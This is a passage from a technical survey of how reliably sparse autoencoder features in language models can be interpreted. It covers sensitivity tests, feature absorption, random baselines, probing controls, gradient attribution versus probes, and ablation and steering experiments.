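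Average scores can hide instability in the scores of individual features. On the smaller model, the mean detection score stayed between 0.655 and 0.688 across four collections of text. But for most of the scores, the ten best features on one draw overlapped with the ten best on another about as much as expected by chance. Some variation between collections is legitimate, because a feature for legal terms will do badly on computer code, but that can't explain differences between two draws from the same source. A high average over hundreds of features is therefore better evidence than a high score for one feature, but anyone asking whether a particular feature contains a particular fact has to rely on that feature's score.

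### Sensitivity on newly written texts

Label scores don't distinguish between two kinds of failure. If a feature labelled "watermelons" doesn't activate on a passage about watermelons, the label may be wrong, or it may correctly describe the passages that activate the feature, but the feature may be unreliable. *Measuring Sparse Autoencoder Feature Sensitivity* (Tian, Tian and Hu, 2025) separates the two by leaving the label out.

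To measure a feature's sensitivity, one study collected 15 short passages on which the feature was active, the ten with the strongest activity and five sampled with a preference for strong activity. It then gave these passages to GPT-4.1-mini, without a description of the feature, and asked it to write ten new texts of the same kind. The feature's sensitivity is the fraction of the new texts on which it is active.

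The main experiment used an SAE with about 1 million features, trained on a middle layer of Google's Gemma 2 2B. Most features had high sensitivity. But of the 1,347 features with a label score of at least 0.9, which a researcher would normally consider the best understood, 82 (6%) were active on no more than half of the new texts, and 23 (2%) on no more than a fifth. Label scores and sensitivity were only weakly correlated (0.24).

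The generated texts might have failed to activate a feature because the language model imitated its real examples badly. Tian and colleagues checked this with human judges, who didn't know which texts were which. The judges rated 79% of the 62 failed texts as indistinguishable from the feature's real examples, and gave the same rating to 83% of the 24 texts that did activate the feature. They considered only one of the failed texts unrelated, though the check was small.

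Larger SAEs had lower average sensitivity, between 0.85 and 0.87 for those with 1 million features, compared with between 0.92 and 0.94 for those with about 65,000. This is awkward because researchers build larger SAEs partly to get more specific features.

The true figures could be lower, because Tian and colleagues excluded any feature with fewer than 15 active passages in 2 million tokens, and any feature that often stopped activating when they cut its passages to a short window. Of the 10,000 features they sampled from the large SAE, only 2,061 remained. A feature for a specific fact would probably activate rarely and might depend on a longer context, so this filter would tend to remove it. A feature that was active on every text would have perfect sensitivity, so the test also has to be combined with a measure of precision.

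### Splitting, absorption and silent features

Low sensitivity sometimes results from the way SAEs are trained. The simplest case is *feature splitting*, as when one San Francisco feature became eleven in the larger SAEs for Claude 3 Sonnet. The broad feature may disappear in the process. *Attribution-Guided Distillation of Matryoshka Sparse Autoencoders* (2025) gives the example of a punctuation feature that splits into features for commas, periods and question marks, leaving none for punctuation in general. Splitting is fairly harmless if researchers notice it, because they can recombine the narrow features.

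*Feature absorption* is harder to notice. Chanin, Wilken-Smith and colleagues discovered it while looking for features that track the first letter of a word (*A is for Absorption*, 2024). In one SAE for Gemma 2 2B, they found a feature that was active on most words starting with S. As a detector for these words, it had an F1 score (a combined measure of precision and recall) of 0.81. But it did not activate on the word "short", although the model could spell the word and a probe could read the first letter from the same activations.

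Instead, a feature for forms of the word "short" was active. Its direction contained a "starts with S" component about a fifth as large as the main feature's, but its activity was about five times as strong, so it added a similar amount of "starts with S" to the reconstruction. When Chanin and colleagues ablated this feature, the model's preference for the letter S fell far more than when they ablated any other. The effect disappeared once they removed the "starts with S" component from the feature's direction.

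The sparsity penalty explains why this happens. Let s be the direction for "starts with S" and w the direction for the rest of what the model represents about the word "short", both of length 1 and at right angles. On "short", the SAE has to reconstruct the activation s + w. An SAE with one feature for each direction activates both at 1, for a total penalty of 2λ. If the second feature instead points in the direction (s + w)/√2, the SAE can reconstruct the activation equally well with that feature alone, at activity √2, for a penalty of about 1.41λ. Training therefore favours the second solution, in which the "starts with S" feature is active on every S word except "short".

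Absorption happens whenever one feature implies another, as "short" implies "starts with S". Chanin and colleagues confirmed this with artificial data made from four known features. The SAE recovered all four when they occurred independently, but when one occurred only with another, the SAE absorbed the general feature into the specific one. They also found absorption in every language-model SAE they tested, and more of it in wider and sparser ones. Their measure probably undercounts absorption because it excludes cases where several features absorb the content together or the main feature is only weakened.

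Facts about well-known things often involve such implications. Suppose an SAE has one feature for things located in Paris and another for the Eiffel Tower. If the model represents the tower's location whenever it processes the name, the sparsity penalty favours moving the "in Paris" component into the tower feature. The "in Paris" feature would then not activate on passages about the tower. A researcher who relied on the two labels would wrongly conclude that the model doesn't represent the location in those passages, because the feature labelled "Eiffel Tower" now includes it.

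A feature's failure to activate is weak evidence that the content is absent. The content may be in a more specific feature, spread over several split features, or in the error term of the sparse autoencoder (SAE). A probe on the full activations is a better check because it doesn't depend on how the SAE divided them up. Newer training methods may reduce the problem. *C²R* (2026), for example, adds a training term to make an SAE's use of features more consistent across samples, and reports significantly less splitting and absorption with no loss of reconstruction accuracy. But Tian and colleagues found that sensitivity also fell with size in Matryoshka SAEs, which were designed to scale better.

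### Cue words and counterexamples

A feature's activation can also reliably track something other than the concept it seems to represent. Models often use words like "wait", "let's" and "therefore" when they write out their reasoning, so a feature that responds only to such words will be much more active on reasoning than on other text. Ma, Liang and colleagues (2026) tested whether this explains the "reasoning features" that other researchers had reported, in *Falsifying Sparse Autoencoder Reasoning Features in Language Models*.

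For each of 22 combinations of model, layer and dataset, researchers compared every feature's activity on worked-out reasoning and on ordinary web text, and kept the 100 features with the largest difference. They then found the words on which each of these features was most active and inserted a few of them into ordinary text. Depending on the combination, between 45% and 90% of the features became noticeably more active, even though the text still contained no reasoning.

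That range includes small effects. Ma and colleagues counted a feature if the average shift was at least 0.2 standard deviations, using the largest shift from several ways of inserting the words. In each combination for their three main models, between 23 and 66 of the 100 features showed a large effect of at least 0.8 standard deviations. Cue words account for many of the candidates, but the 90% figure overstates how many are simple word detectors.

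The features that passed this test went on to a second one. Gemini 3 Pro analyzed the passages that activated each feature, generated a hypothesis about what the feature responded to, and wrote two kinds of counterexample. The first was text without reasoning that was meant to activate the feature, such as a complaint beginning with "Okay" about a noisy coffee machine. It counted if the feature's activation exceeded half of its maximum on the original reasoning passages. The second was a paraphrase of a reasoning passage that was meant to keep the feature inactive, and it counted if the activation stayed below 10% of that maximum. The model had up to ten rounds to find three of each. Ma and colleagues tested 248 features this way and classified none as a genuine reasoning feature.

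This result shows that none of the 248 features tracks reasoning without exception, but not how often they fail, because the language model was searching for failures and could stop after finding three of each kind. Even a feature with 99% precision and 99% sensitivity might fail such a test. Ma and colleagues also limit their conclusion to single features and acknowledge that a model could represent reasoning through many features at once.

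The same method would work well for factual features. It might even be easier to apply, since people agree more easily on whether a text places the Eiffel Tower in Paris than on whether it contains reasoning. A researcher could insert "Eiffel" into a passage about the engineer, and could rewrite a passage about the tower's location so that it replaces the tower's name with "the iron tower that Parisians once wanted to pull down".

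### Random networks and random dictionaries

All these tests compare a feature with text. Another check is to see what scores a model that has learned nothing would get. Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025), in *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, trained SAEs on Pythia models with 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters, and on copies of those models with random weights. In some copies they randomised all the weights, and in others they kept the trained vectors for individual tokens. They had Llama 3.1 70B write and score labels for 100 features from each SAE.

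In many settings, the random models' features scored about as well as the trained models'. As a control, Heap and colleagues gave a trained model a new random vector each time a token occurred, so no token had a consistent representation. This control scored close to chance, so the scoring procedure was working.

This is probably because a word always enters the network as the same vector, so even random layers turn it into a fairly consistent pattern, and an SAE can find a feature for it. One such feature was active on the word "tasks" and another on "small". In the random models, features at every depth tended to respond to only one or a few tokens. In the trained models, features in later layers responded to a wider range of tokens, and some of these still had accurate labels. An average label score does not measure this difference.

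Heap and colleagues say that their result does not show that SAEs fail to find meaningful features in trained models. In 2023, Bricken and colleagues found that label scores separated a trained one-layer transformer from a random one, and Heap and colleagues also saw a larger gap between trained and random models among their smallest models. Label scores can also differ between models that predict text equally well. In *Sparse Transformer*, specially designed neurons scored 0.866, compared with 0.605 for neurons in an ordinary model with equal predictive performance.

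The feature for "small" in a random network responds to the word "small", so its high score is correct as a claim about its response. But a network with entirely random weights has not learned anything, including where the Eiffel Tower is. Because its features can still have accurate labels, an accurate label is not by itself evidence that a feature contains something the model has learned.

In *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026) instead kept the trained language models, including Gemma 2 2B and Llama 3 8B, and randomised parts of the SAE. In the *frozen decoder* version, the feature directions stayed at their random starting values while the encoder learned as usual. The *frozen encoder* version fixed at random how each feature responds to the activations, except for its threshold. In the *soft-frozen decoder* version, training could move each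 direction only if its cosine similarity with the random starting direction stayed at 0.8 or more.

Korznikov and colleagues scored labels for 200 features from each SAE by detection, using 50 passages where the feature was active and 50 where it was inactive. The baselines reached 0.87, compared with 0.90 for fully trained SAEs. They present this as a criticism of the scores, not a verdict on SAEs, and suggest that a new SAE design should clearly beat such baselines before anyone credits it with finding real features.

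The comparison is less damaging than it looks, because the closest match came from the soft-frozen decoder, which is not very random. A direction with a cosine similarity of 0.8 to its starting point can have a similarity of 0.6 to any direction at right angles to that starting point, since 0.8² + 0.6² = 1. Two random directions in Gemma 2 2B's residual stream, which has 2,304 dimensions, typically have a similarity of about 0.02. The soft-frozen SAE could therefore learn much about the directions of the model's features, and its encoder was free to learn when each feature should be active. The frozen encoder is the better baseline for a response claim because it randomises the response itself. Only about 30% of its features scored above 0.7.

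Korznikov and colleagues also tested four SAE designs on artificial activations built from 3,200 known features in 100 dimensions. Some features were much more common than others, as in real text. Each design explained about 71% of the variance, but three recovered only 7–9% of the true features, almost all among the most common, and the fourth recovered 43%. Real features may be easier to find than these, which occurred independently and had random directions. But if the pattern holds in language models, features for rarely mentioned facts are among the least likely to appear in an SAE's dictionary.

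## Why co-activation does not show that a feature is used

Suppose a feature passes all of these tests. It is active on passages that place the Eiffel Tower in Paris, however they word it, and inactive on passages that change the tower, the city or the relation. It is natural to conclude that the model uses this feature when it answers "Paris". The reasoning has three premises:

1. The feature is active when the text expresses the fact and inactive otherwise.
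2. The best explanation of this pattern is that the feature encodes the fact.
3. A model uses the information it encodes.

If all three premises were true, showing that a feature responds to a fact would be enough to show that it carries that fact. But the same activation data also fit an alternative to each premise.

Researchers can establish the first premise only for the texts they test, where the feature and the fact may occur together because of a shared cause, such as topic or wording. Passages that place the Eiffel Tower in Paris are often travel writing, so a feature for travel writing about Paris would be active on most of them. Joshi and colleagues conclude that a feature's label is relative to a *contrast set*, the texts a researcher chose to compare. If the honest statements in the set also tend to be formal, the label "formality" might fit a feature labelled "honesty" equally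 well. Hard negatives, such as formal but dishonest statements, can help distinguish the two labels, but researchers can only test for alternatives they have thought of.

The second premise can fail because the feature doesn't match the variables the model uses. For example, a model might encode every landmark's location as two numbers, one for east–west and one for north–south, both of which later layers use. An SAE could easily produce a feature that points towards Paris in the plane defined by these numbers. The feature would be active on Parisian landmarks, and ablating it would affect the model's answer because it would shift both numbers. But no layer uses "in Paris" as a single variable, and an SAE could divide the same plane into features in many other ways. Joshi and colleagues note that evidence for a subspace does not single out any particular axes within it.

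The third premise would be false if the feature were a copy that nothing else in the network uses, like feature b in the earlier toy model. Such copies are plausible in a large model. Its residual stream has thousands of dimensions, and each layer adds to it, so information in a token's starting vector stays there unless a later layer cancels it. Training penalises bad predictions, but it penalises unused information only where that information interferes with something useful. A network with limited room does have a reason to drop what it does not need. In *From Geometric Recovery to Causal Validation*, Bal (2026) trained a small network to compress 32 inputs of decreasing importance into 8 dimensions, and the trained network left out the 10 least important ones.

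### What researchers learned from probing

Researchers tested the third premise on probes before they applied SAEs to language models. According to Barez and colleagues, between 2016 and 2019 researchers found many kinds of information in activations, such as syntactic categories, semantic roles and sentence length. It was less clear what an accurate probe implied.

A probe's accuracy might reflect what the probe has learned rather than what the model encodes. Hewitt and Liang (2019), in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, examined this with ELMo, an early language model. They trained probes to predict each word's part of speech from ELMo's activations, using 45 possible labels. They then trained the same kinds of probe on a *control task*, which randomly assigned one of the 45 labels to each word in the vocabulary, so that "cat" might always count as an adverb. ELMo cannot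 have encoded these random labels, so a probe can succeed only by recognising each word and memorising its label. Hewitt and Liang define a probe's *selectivity* as its accuracy on the part-of-speech task minus its accuracy on the control task.

A probe with one hidden layer scored 97.3% on the real task and 92.8% on the control task, for a selectivity of 4.5 points. A linear probe did about as well on the real task (97.2%) but much worse on the control task (71.2%), for a selectivity of 26.0 points. The linear probe's accuracy is therefore better evidence about ELMo. Comparing selectivity instead of accuracy can also change which layer looks better. Linear probes were slightly more accurate on ELMo's first layer than on its second (97.2% against 96.6%), but more selective on the second (31.4 points against 26.0).

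*Information-Theoretic Probing for Linguistic Structure* (2020) agrees that probes need a baseline but objects to using control tasks as that baseline. A control task always gives "love" the same label, even though the word can be a noun or a verb. Pure memorisation is therefore the best strategy, and the task hardly resembles language. This objection is weaker for facts, because naming a country's capital mostly requires memorising pairs, and a control task that assigns each country a random city would look very similar.

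SAE training uses no labels, so an SAE feature cannot memorise them as a probe can. But a researcher who searches millions of features for the best match to a few dozen passages may find one that matches by chance.

Even when the information is in the activations, the model may not need it. In *Probing the Probing Paradigm*, Ravichander, Belinkov and Hovy (2020) trained networks to judge whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it, or does neither. They trained some networks only on pairs in which both main verbs were in the past tense, about 70,000 in all. Tense never varied in these pairs, so it could not help a network choose an answer. They then tested whether a probe could read tense from the network's activations on other sentences. For the simplest network, which adds up word vectors, the probe was 82.2% accurate. It was 82.4% accurate for the same kind of network trained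 on an equal number of ordinary pairs, and guessing would give 50%.

Much of this information came from the networks' initial word vectors, which were pretrained on general text. With random initial vectors, the tense probe's accuracy on the simplest network fell from 84% to 60%, which is still above chance. In a separate experiment with artificial data, Ravichander and colleagues found that networks encoded a property even when it was random noise with respect to the task.

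These networks were small and were not transformers. A language model is a harder case, because almost any property of a text helps to predict some later word. The third premise is therefore fairly plausible if it means that the model uses the information somewhere, but much less plausible if it means that the model uses it to produce a particular output, such as "Paris".

A more direct test is to remove the information and see whether the model's behaviour changes. Elazar and colleagues did this with BERT in *Amnesic Probing* (2020). In one experiment, they erased part-of-speech information from BERT's activations, passed the result to the layer that predicts words, and measured the effect on the predictions. If a linear probe reads a property along a direction w of length 1, the simplest way to erase it is

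h′ = h − (w · h)w

which sets the activation's component along w to zero and leaves the rest unchanged. Elazar and colleagues found that an accurate probe for a property did not mean that BERT used the property to predict words. (Erasure also has to meet Harding's condition of leaving other information intact.)

### The same inference in neuroscience

Neuroscientists face a similar problem when they train classifiers on recordings of brain activity, for example to tell whether a person is looking at a face or a house. Much of this work assumes that if researchers can decode information from a pattern of neural activity, this is strong evidence about what the pattern represents. Ritchie, Kaplan and Klein (2017) call this assumption the *decoder's dictum* and argue in *Decoding the Brain* that it is false. The classifier is not part of the brain, and it may rely on differences that no other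 brain region responds to.

*Mechanistic Interpretability Needs a Logic of Inference* (Hu, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) connects the two fields and cites evidence from people for the distinction between represented and used information. In a 2018 study, Grootswagers and colleagues could decode the category of a visual stimulus from many parts of the visual system, but only some of these representations predicted how people categorised it. This test is stricter than decoding alone because it relates brain activity to behaviour as well as to the stimulus. But it is still correlational, and a region could predict behaviour because it receives a copy of the signal that controls the behaviour.

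The choice of unit also matters when studying the brain. Hu and colleagues describe work on the prefrontal cortex in which researchers could still decode task variables after excluding every neuron that was individually selective for them. Researchers who studied only the selective neurons would have missed the information in the others. Hu and colleagues therefore recommend treating the choice of unit, whether a neuron, a feature or a whole population, as a hypothesis to test.

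Interpretability researchers who have a model's weights can calculate how a small change in any activation would affect its output, which gives them a large advantage over neuroscientists. Guo, Li and Chen (2026), in *What Do Sparse Autoencoder Feature Discovery Scores Identify?*, show how much this advantage matters.

### What activations alone can determine

Suppose an activation has two entries, h₁ and h₂, and h₂ is 0 on every text in the data. A researcher records many activations with the model's outputs and finds that the output always equals h₁. At least two functions fit this record perfectly:

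F = h₁

F = h₁ + 5h₂

The researcher now plans to steer the model by adding (1, 1) to the activation. The first function predicts that the output will rise by 1, and the second predicts a rise of 6. If we replace the 5 with any number t, the predicted change is 1 + t, which can take any value, including a negative one. More data of the same kind will not determine t because h₂ never varies.

Guo and colleagues prove a general version of this. Let V be the space spanned by all the differences between activations in the data. Adding a linear function that is constant along V changes the model's response to some edits but none of the recorded outputs. If the average edit is even partly outside V, the record does not determine the size or sign of that edit's effect. Neither does any statistic calculated from the record, including correlations, differences between averages and the weights of a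 probe.

In the experiments, almost all of a typical steering edit was outside the observed space, partly because Guo and colleagues analysed prompts in groups of at most eleven, and eleven points span at most ten dimensions. A large and varied collection of text would leave fewer directions unexplored, but dormant directions would still be among them.

The proof applies only to someone who has the record and nothing else. Access to the weights removes the limit, because it allows a researcher to calculate the *gradient*, which gives the rate at which the output changes with each entry of the activation. In the example, the gradient is (1, 0) for the first function and (1, 5) for the second, so one calculation tells them apart. For a real model, it takes one backward pass per prompt, the same operation that training uses. Guo and colleagues multiply the gradient by the planned edit and average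 over prompts to get the edit's *attribution*:

α = E[Δ(H) · ∇F(H)]

Here H is the activation, Δ(H) is the edit and ∇F(H) is the gradient. Attribution is a first-order estimate, so it is accurate for small edits and can be wrong for large ones.

### Why a probe mispredicts an edit

To see how far correlation and attribution differ, Guo and colleagues fitted a different kind of probe, a straight line that predicts the model's output from an activation's score along one feature's direction at the final token. The slope of the line multiplied by the average change in the score gives ρ, the probe's prediction for the edit. The difference from the attribution has exactly three parts:

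ρ − α = s + c − e

Guo and colleagues give a small example of each.

- The *Stein residual*, s, arises when the output does not follow a straight line. Let an activation h be −1 or 1 equally often, and let F = h³. The line through the two points has a slope of 1, but the gradient, 3h², is 3 at both. For an edit that adds 1, the probe predicts a rise of 1 and the gradient a rise of 3, so s = −2.
- The *omitted-variable term*, c, arises when the feature varies together with something else that affects the output. Let h₁ and h₂ always be equal, and let F = h₂. A probe on h₁ has a slope of 1, but changing h₁ alone does nothing, so c = 1. In this example, h₁ is a copy that nothing reads.
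- The *edit–gradient covariance*, e, arises when the edit is larger on the prompts where the model is more sensitive. Let h be 0 or 2 equally often, let F = h²/4, and let the edit be ablation, which subtracts all of h. The slope is 0.5 and the average edit is −1, so the probe predicts −0.5. The gradient, h/2, is 0 on half the prompts and 1 on the others, where the edit is −2. The attribution is therefore (0 − 2)/2 = −1, and e = −0.5.

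The probe correctly predicts the effect of the ablation in the last example. The output falls from 1 to 0 on half the prompts, an average change of −0.5. The attribution is twice as large because it treats a curve as a straight line. The formula describes how the two predictions differ, but only an experiment can show which one is closer for a real model.

Guo and colleagues ran such experiments on GPT-2, two Gemma 2 models and Llama 3.1 8B. Their eleven tasks included naming a country's capital or language and a person's birthplace. In one example, Gemma 2 9B assigns a 34.9% probability to "Turkish" as the completion of "In Turkey, people commonly speak". They used a statistical method to select 39 features for this task, based on the features' activations and the model's outputs. Ablating the top-ranked feature barely changed the probability. Ablating the 23rd raised it to 40.3%, so this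 feature had been lowering the probability of the correct answer. Guo and colleagues chose the example after seeing their overall results, so it is only an illustration.

Across the features this method selected, the attribution for steering was typically 3–5% of what the probe predicted. When Guo and colleagues steered the features with the largest probe slopes by small amounts, the outputs changed almost exactly as the attribution predicted. They also ablated single features. Among ablations that had any effect, gradients correctly predicted the direction of the effect in 91–97% of cases, depending on the model, and probes did so in 17–35%.

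The probes' figure is below chance because a prediction of zero counts as a miss. In three of the four models, about a third of the selected features had a noticeable attribution but a probe prediction of practically zero. Nearly all of these features were inactive at the final token, the only position the probe used. This matters for facts because a feature for the subject may be active on "Turkey" but inactive by the end of the sentence. Probes that averaged over all positions mostly avoided this problem but still overestimated the effects overall.

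Gradient-based attribution also has limits. When Guo and colleagues steered features at five times their maximum observed activity, the actual effect in most cases differed from the attribution by more than half the attribution's size. Even an accurate attribution does not show that the model reaches its answer only through that feature.

### Features that match in direction but are never active

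Researchers also use correlational evidence from comparing directions. If they know or have estimated the direction that represents some content, they can look for an SAE feature that points the same way, often counting a cosine similarity of at least 0.90 as a match. Bal tested such matches with an intervention in the small network described above. The network represents 22 of its inputs well, and their true directions are known exactly.

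Bal trained a good SAE and a deliberately poor one on this network, matched each of the 22 inputs to the closest SAE feature, and ablated that feature. In the poor SAE, 17 of the 22 features were never active in 500 samples that contained the matching input, so ablating them did nothing. The same was true of 2 of the 22 in the good SAE.

The 77% in the first result is 17 of all 22 matches, and only one of those 17 reached the 0.90 standard. The abstract is therefore misleading when it presents the result as up to 77% of the features that pass that standard. In a second run, Bal applied the standard first and found that 3 of 18 features were inert in the poor SAE and 2 of 22 in the good one. Bal also tested a published SAE for GPT-2 with 83 concepts, using a lower standard of 0.5 because the true directions were unknown. Seven concepts had a match, and one of the seven matching features was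 inert.

The inert features in the good SAE had cosine similarities above 0.999. The network had placed pairs of inputs on the same axis, pointing in opposite directions, and the SAE had learned one feature for each axis. SAE features cannot have negative activity, so each feature was active for one input in the pair and never for the other. The matching procedure ignored the sign and matched the feature to both inputs. When Bal steered such a feature in the negative direction, the output for the input that never activated it rose sharply, and the other outputs hardly changed. The effect claim was therefore true for that input as well.

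This audit is evidence against matching by direction more than against activation records. Every inert feature would have failed the simplest activation test, presenting the content and checking whether the feature is active. Matching by direction was still informative on average. In the first run, similarity correlated at 0.66 with the logarithm of how specifically ablation affected the intended output.

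### How papers word their claims

Because correlational evidence is so limited, it matters whether papers describe it accurately. Joshi and colleagues argue that every interpretability claim should specify the quantity being estimated, the intervention that would measure it, and the alternative explanations that the evidence cannot exclude. For a probe, the quantity is how well it can read a concept from the activations. How much the output changes when someone edits the concept is a different quantity, and it could vary among many representations that give the same probe result.

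In a pilot study, they examined 186 claims from 50 papers. Claude Opus 4.5, with some human oversight, classified each claim by the kind of evidence the method provided (association, intervention or counterfactual) and the kind the wording implied. Of the 185 claims with a valid score, 53.5% used wording that could imply a stronger kind of evidence than the method provided. Most of these were one level too strong, as when a paper patched some components and called them "the circuit". Wording that was two levels too strong, as when a paper used a probe and wrote that the model "encodes" something, appeared in 12.4% of all claims. The rate of overstatement was nearly the same in abstracts as elsewhere, so lack of space does not explain it.

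The percentage depends heavily on how one reads a few common words. It fell to 47% when Joshi and colleagues excused claims that rested only on conventional phrases such as "the circuit", and to 42% when the same model repeated the classification with a fixed prompt. When seven language models classified what the wording implied, their answers matched only moderately. Joshi and colleagues also treat "encodes" inconsistently. Their instructions to the models classed the word as counterfactual, but their checklist for other researchers requires only evidence of association for "X encodes Y". Many authors probably use the word in that weaker sense.

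The results show that a reader cannot tell from the word "encodes" if anyone has tested whether the model uses the information. Joshi and colleagues say explicitly that the results do not show that the papers' findings are unreliable. "Encodes" also appears in the second and third premises of the argument above. If it means only that the information is present, the second premise is easier to support, but the third needs separate evidence.

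### What activation evidence is good for

Activation evidence is still useful, partly because it narrows down which SAE features could have an effect when ablated. A feature that is inactive throughout a prompt contributes nothing to the reconstruction, so ablating it there changes nothing. In the largest Claude 3 Sonnet SAE, fewer than 300 of some 34 million features are active on an average token, so the activations on one token rule out an ablation effect at that position for more than 99.99% of the features. An inactive feature can still carry information by its absence, if it would have been active on a different subject. Researchers can then use gradients or interventions to sort through the few hundred active features.

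Activation statistics sometimes choose features better than gradients do. Guo and colleagues used several methods to select sets of up to ten features and compared the effects of ablating them on new prompts. For every model and task, the sets with the highest attributions had larger effects than the sets chosen by simple correlation. But on Gemma 2 2B, the more elaborate statistical method from the Turkish example chose sets with a larger average effect than attribution did. Guo and colleagues still recommend using statistical scores to find candidates and getting separate evidence for any claim about an intervention. Activation records also do not require researchers to choose an output in advance, whereas a gradient has to be computed for a particular output.

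Neuroscience also gives some evidence that selective activation can indicate use. Researchers found neurons that respond selectively to faces by recording from them, and later experiments that stimulated or inactivated such neurons confirmed that they are involved in perceiving faces. But Hu and colleagues cite studies of artificial networks in which a unit's selectivity was a poor guide to its importance for the task.

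Monitoring may need only a response claim, as in the earlier case of an external detector. But the feature has to stay reliable on new text, so a shared cause is a more serious problem here than an unread copy. For example, a detector based on a feature that tracks travel writing will miss the tower's location in an engineering report. Bal recommends using a feature's activity only to select cases for closer review, alongside checks on the model's output.

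Activation raises the probability that a feature has a causal role, by an amount that depends on the contrast set. Suppose that 5% of features help to produce an answer, that 90% of these are active on texts expressing the fact, and that 30% of the other features are too. Finding that a feature is active then raises the probability that it helps from 5% to 0.045 / (0.045 + 0.285), or about 14%. If hard negatives reduce the 30% to 3%, the probability rises to 61%. Better contrasts could raise it further by excluding features that respond to topic or wording, but they cannot exclude unread copies, which are active on exactly the same texts as the features they copy. Distinguishing copies from the originals requires the model's weights or an intervention.

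## What ablation and steering show

Ablating a feature leaves the output unchanged if the feature only carries a copy of information that the rest of the model doesn't use. If an edit to the feature changes the output, then the claim that the feature affects the output is true for that edit on that prompt. Whether the result supports any further claim depends on what the experimenter changed and measured.

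### Choices in an experiment

Suppose we want to know whether a feature labelled "Eiffel Tower" helps a model complete "The Eiffel Tower is in" with "Paris". To test this by ablation, we have to choose what value to replace the feature's activation with, which token positions to edit, and how to measure the output.

Setting a feature to zero is a natural way to ablate it if it is usually off, but an odd one if it is nearly always on. Suppose a feature has an activity of 10 on passages about Paris and 8 on all others, both kinds of passage are equally common, and a later layer adds the activity to the score for "Paris". Setting the feature to zero on a Paris passage lowers the score by 10, although the two kinds of passage differ by only 2. Setting it to its average, 9, lowers the score by 1 and keeps most of the contribution that all passages share. In *When the Coffee Feature Activates on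 Coffins*, Ronge, Maier and Eberhardt (2026) found several features in public SAEs for Llama 3.1 8B that were active on more than 90% of tokens, including one labelled as discussions of climate change. The average also depends on which texts are used to compute it. Averaging only over passages about Paris gives a replacement value of 10, so the ablation does nothing on those passages.

The position of an ablation matters because attention copies information to later positions. A feature for the tower is probably active at "Tower", so ablating it only at the final "in" may have no effect. Ablating it at "Tower" in layer 15 also doesn't remove what attention already copied to later positions in layers 1 to 14.

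To measure the output, researchers often use the *logit*, the raw score that a model computes for each token before it converts the scores into probabilities. If only two cities are in the running and "Paris" leads by d, its probability is

p = 1 / (1 + e^(−d))

An ablation that cuts the logit lead of "Paris" from 6 to 2 lowers its probability from 99.8% to 88.1%. One that cuts the lead from 1 to −3 lowers the probability from 73.1% to 4.7%. The feature contributed 4 to the lead in both cases, but someone who recorded only the model's top answer would see an effect only in the second. The logit for "Paris" alone can also mislead, because an edit that lowers every city's logit equally doesn't change which city the model names. It is better to compare the logit for "Paris" with those for other cities.

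Steering requires a choice of strength as well. Ronge and colleagues gave Llama 3.1 the prompt "My favorite sport is", which it normally continued with baseball, and steered a feature labelled as mentions of tennis. The model wrote about soccer and basketball with a coefficient of 1, and about tennis with a coefficient of 2. A researcher who tried only the smaller value would have concluded that the label was wrong. Lamsiyah and colleagues note that the same coefficient can also produce edits of different sizes in different SAEs, because the feature directions may have different lengths. A feature's maximum activity can be a poor guide for choosing the strength too, because some features in Llama 3.1 reach their maximum only on the marker that opens every text, where their activity can be orders of magnitude higher than on ordinary words.

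Ablation and steering support slightly different claims. Ablation removes something the unedited model computed on the prompt, so if the output changes, the feature was contributing to it. This is part of what a carrying claim requires, but it doesn't show what the feature contributed. Ablating the feature for well-known entities described earlier would change the output on the Eiffel Tower prompt, even though that feature carries nothing about Paris. Steering a feature to a value it never normally reaches supports only an effect claim, and even a dormant direction can change the output when steered this way.

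### Necessity and sufficiency

Researchers often summarise such results by calling a feature necessary or sufficient for a behaviour. Both terms need a set of prompts and a particular edit to have a definite meaning:

- A feature is *necessary* for an output, relative to some prompts and an edit that removes the feature, if the model gives the output on those prompts and stops giving it after the edit.
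- A feature is *sufficient* for an output, relative to some prompts and an edit that adds the feature, if the model does not give the output on those prompts and starts giving it after the edit.

A feature could be necessary for the model to predict "Paris" after "The Eiffel Tower is in" but not after "I spent a week in Paris and saw the Eiffel Tower, which is in", because there the model can copy the answer from the text. Adding the feature might be sufficient to make the model predict "Paris" after "The Colosseum is in" but not after "The Colosseum was built in", where the model normally predicts a date.

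The effect of steering can depend heavily on the prompt. Lamsiyah and colleagues discuss an experiment in which researchers amplified a group of sentiment features in Gemma 2 2B while the model classified film reviews. The model's F1 score rose from 45.3 to 82.5 with one wording of the prompt, but only from 86.4 to 89.4 with another. Someone who tested only the second prompt would have concluded that the features had little effect.

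### Controls

An edit can change the output for reasons unrelated to the feature's supposed content. Researchers use several controls to exclude these:

- *Preserving the reconstruction error*, as in the formula given earlier, rules out the loss of that error as the cause.
- A *null edit* runs the whole procedure without changing the feature. If the output shifts anyway, there is a fault in the procedure.
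- A *random direction of equal size* shows how much the output changes when the activations move equally far in an arbitrary direction. It rules out the possibility that any disturbance of that size would do.
- A *wrong feature* is another feature from the same SAE that is active at the same position. It is a harder control than a random direction, because later layers are more likely to read a direction that the model actually uses.
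- *Natural replacement values* come from other real texts. They reduce the risk that the effect occurs only at values the model never produces, although a natural value for one feature can still be unnatural in combination with the others.
- *Off-target measurements* check outputs that should stay the same. An edit to the tower's location should not change the tower's height, the capital of France or the model's grammar.

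Liu and Deng (2026), in *What Does a Sparse Autoencoder Feature Do?*, used the model's weights to predict which token each feature promotes. They then ablated up to 100 features with clear predictions in each of several layers of Gemma 2 9B and Llama 3.1 8B. As a matched comparison for each one, they ablated a feature without a clear prediction that was active at the same position and had a direction of the same length. The features with clear predictions had the larger effect on the logit in 88–100% of pairs, depending on the layer. Their median effect was between 0.8 and 7.1, compared with 0.02 to 0.13 for the comparison features. The size of the edit therefore does not explain the difference. But the prompts were the ones that activated each feature most strongly, so the effects on ordinary text may be smaller.

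Not every experiment needs every control. A failed off-target test, for instance, counts against the claim that an effect is specific but not against the effect itself. Lamsiyah and colleagues, whose survey covers 138 studies and appeared in October 2026, grade evidence separately for each kind of claim:

| Claim | Weak evidence | Moderate evidence | Stronger evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| The label describes the feature | The label fits selected active passages | The label predicts activity on new active and inactive passages | The label also passes hard negatives and counterexamples, and fits this feature better than similar ones |
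| The feature predicts something | A correlation in the training data | Accurate prediction on new data, compared with a baseline | Good performance on other kinds of data, with checks for confounders and leaked answers |
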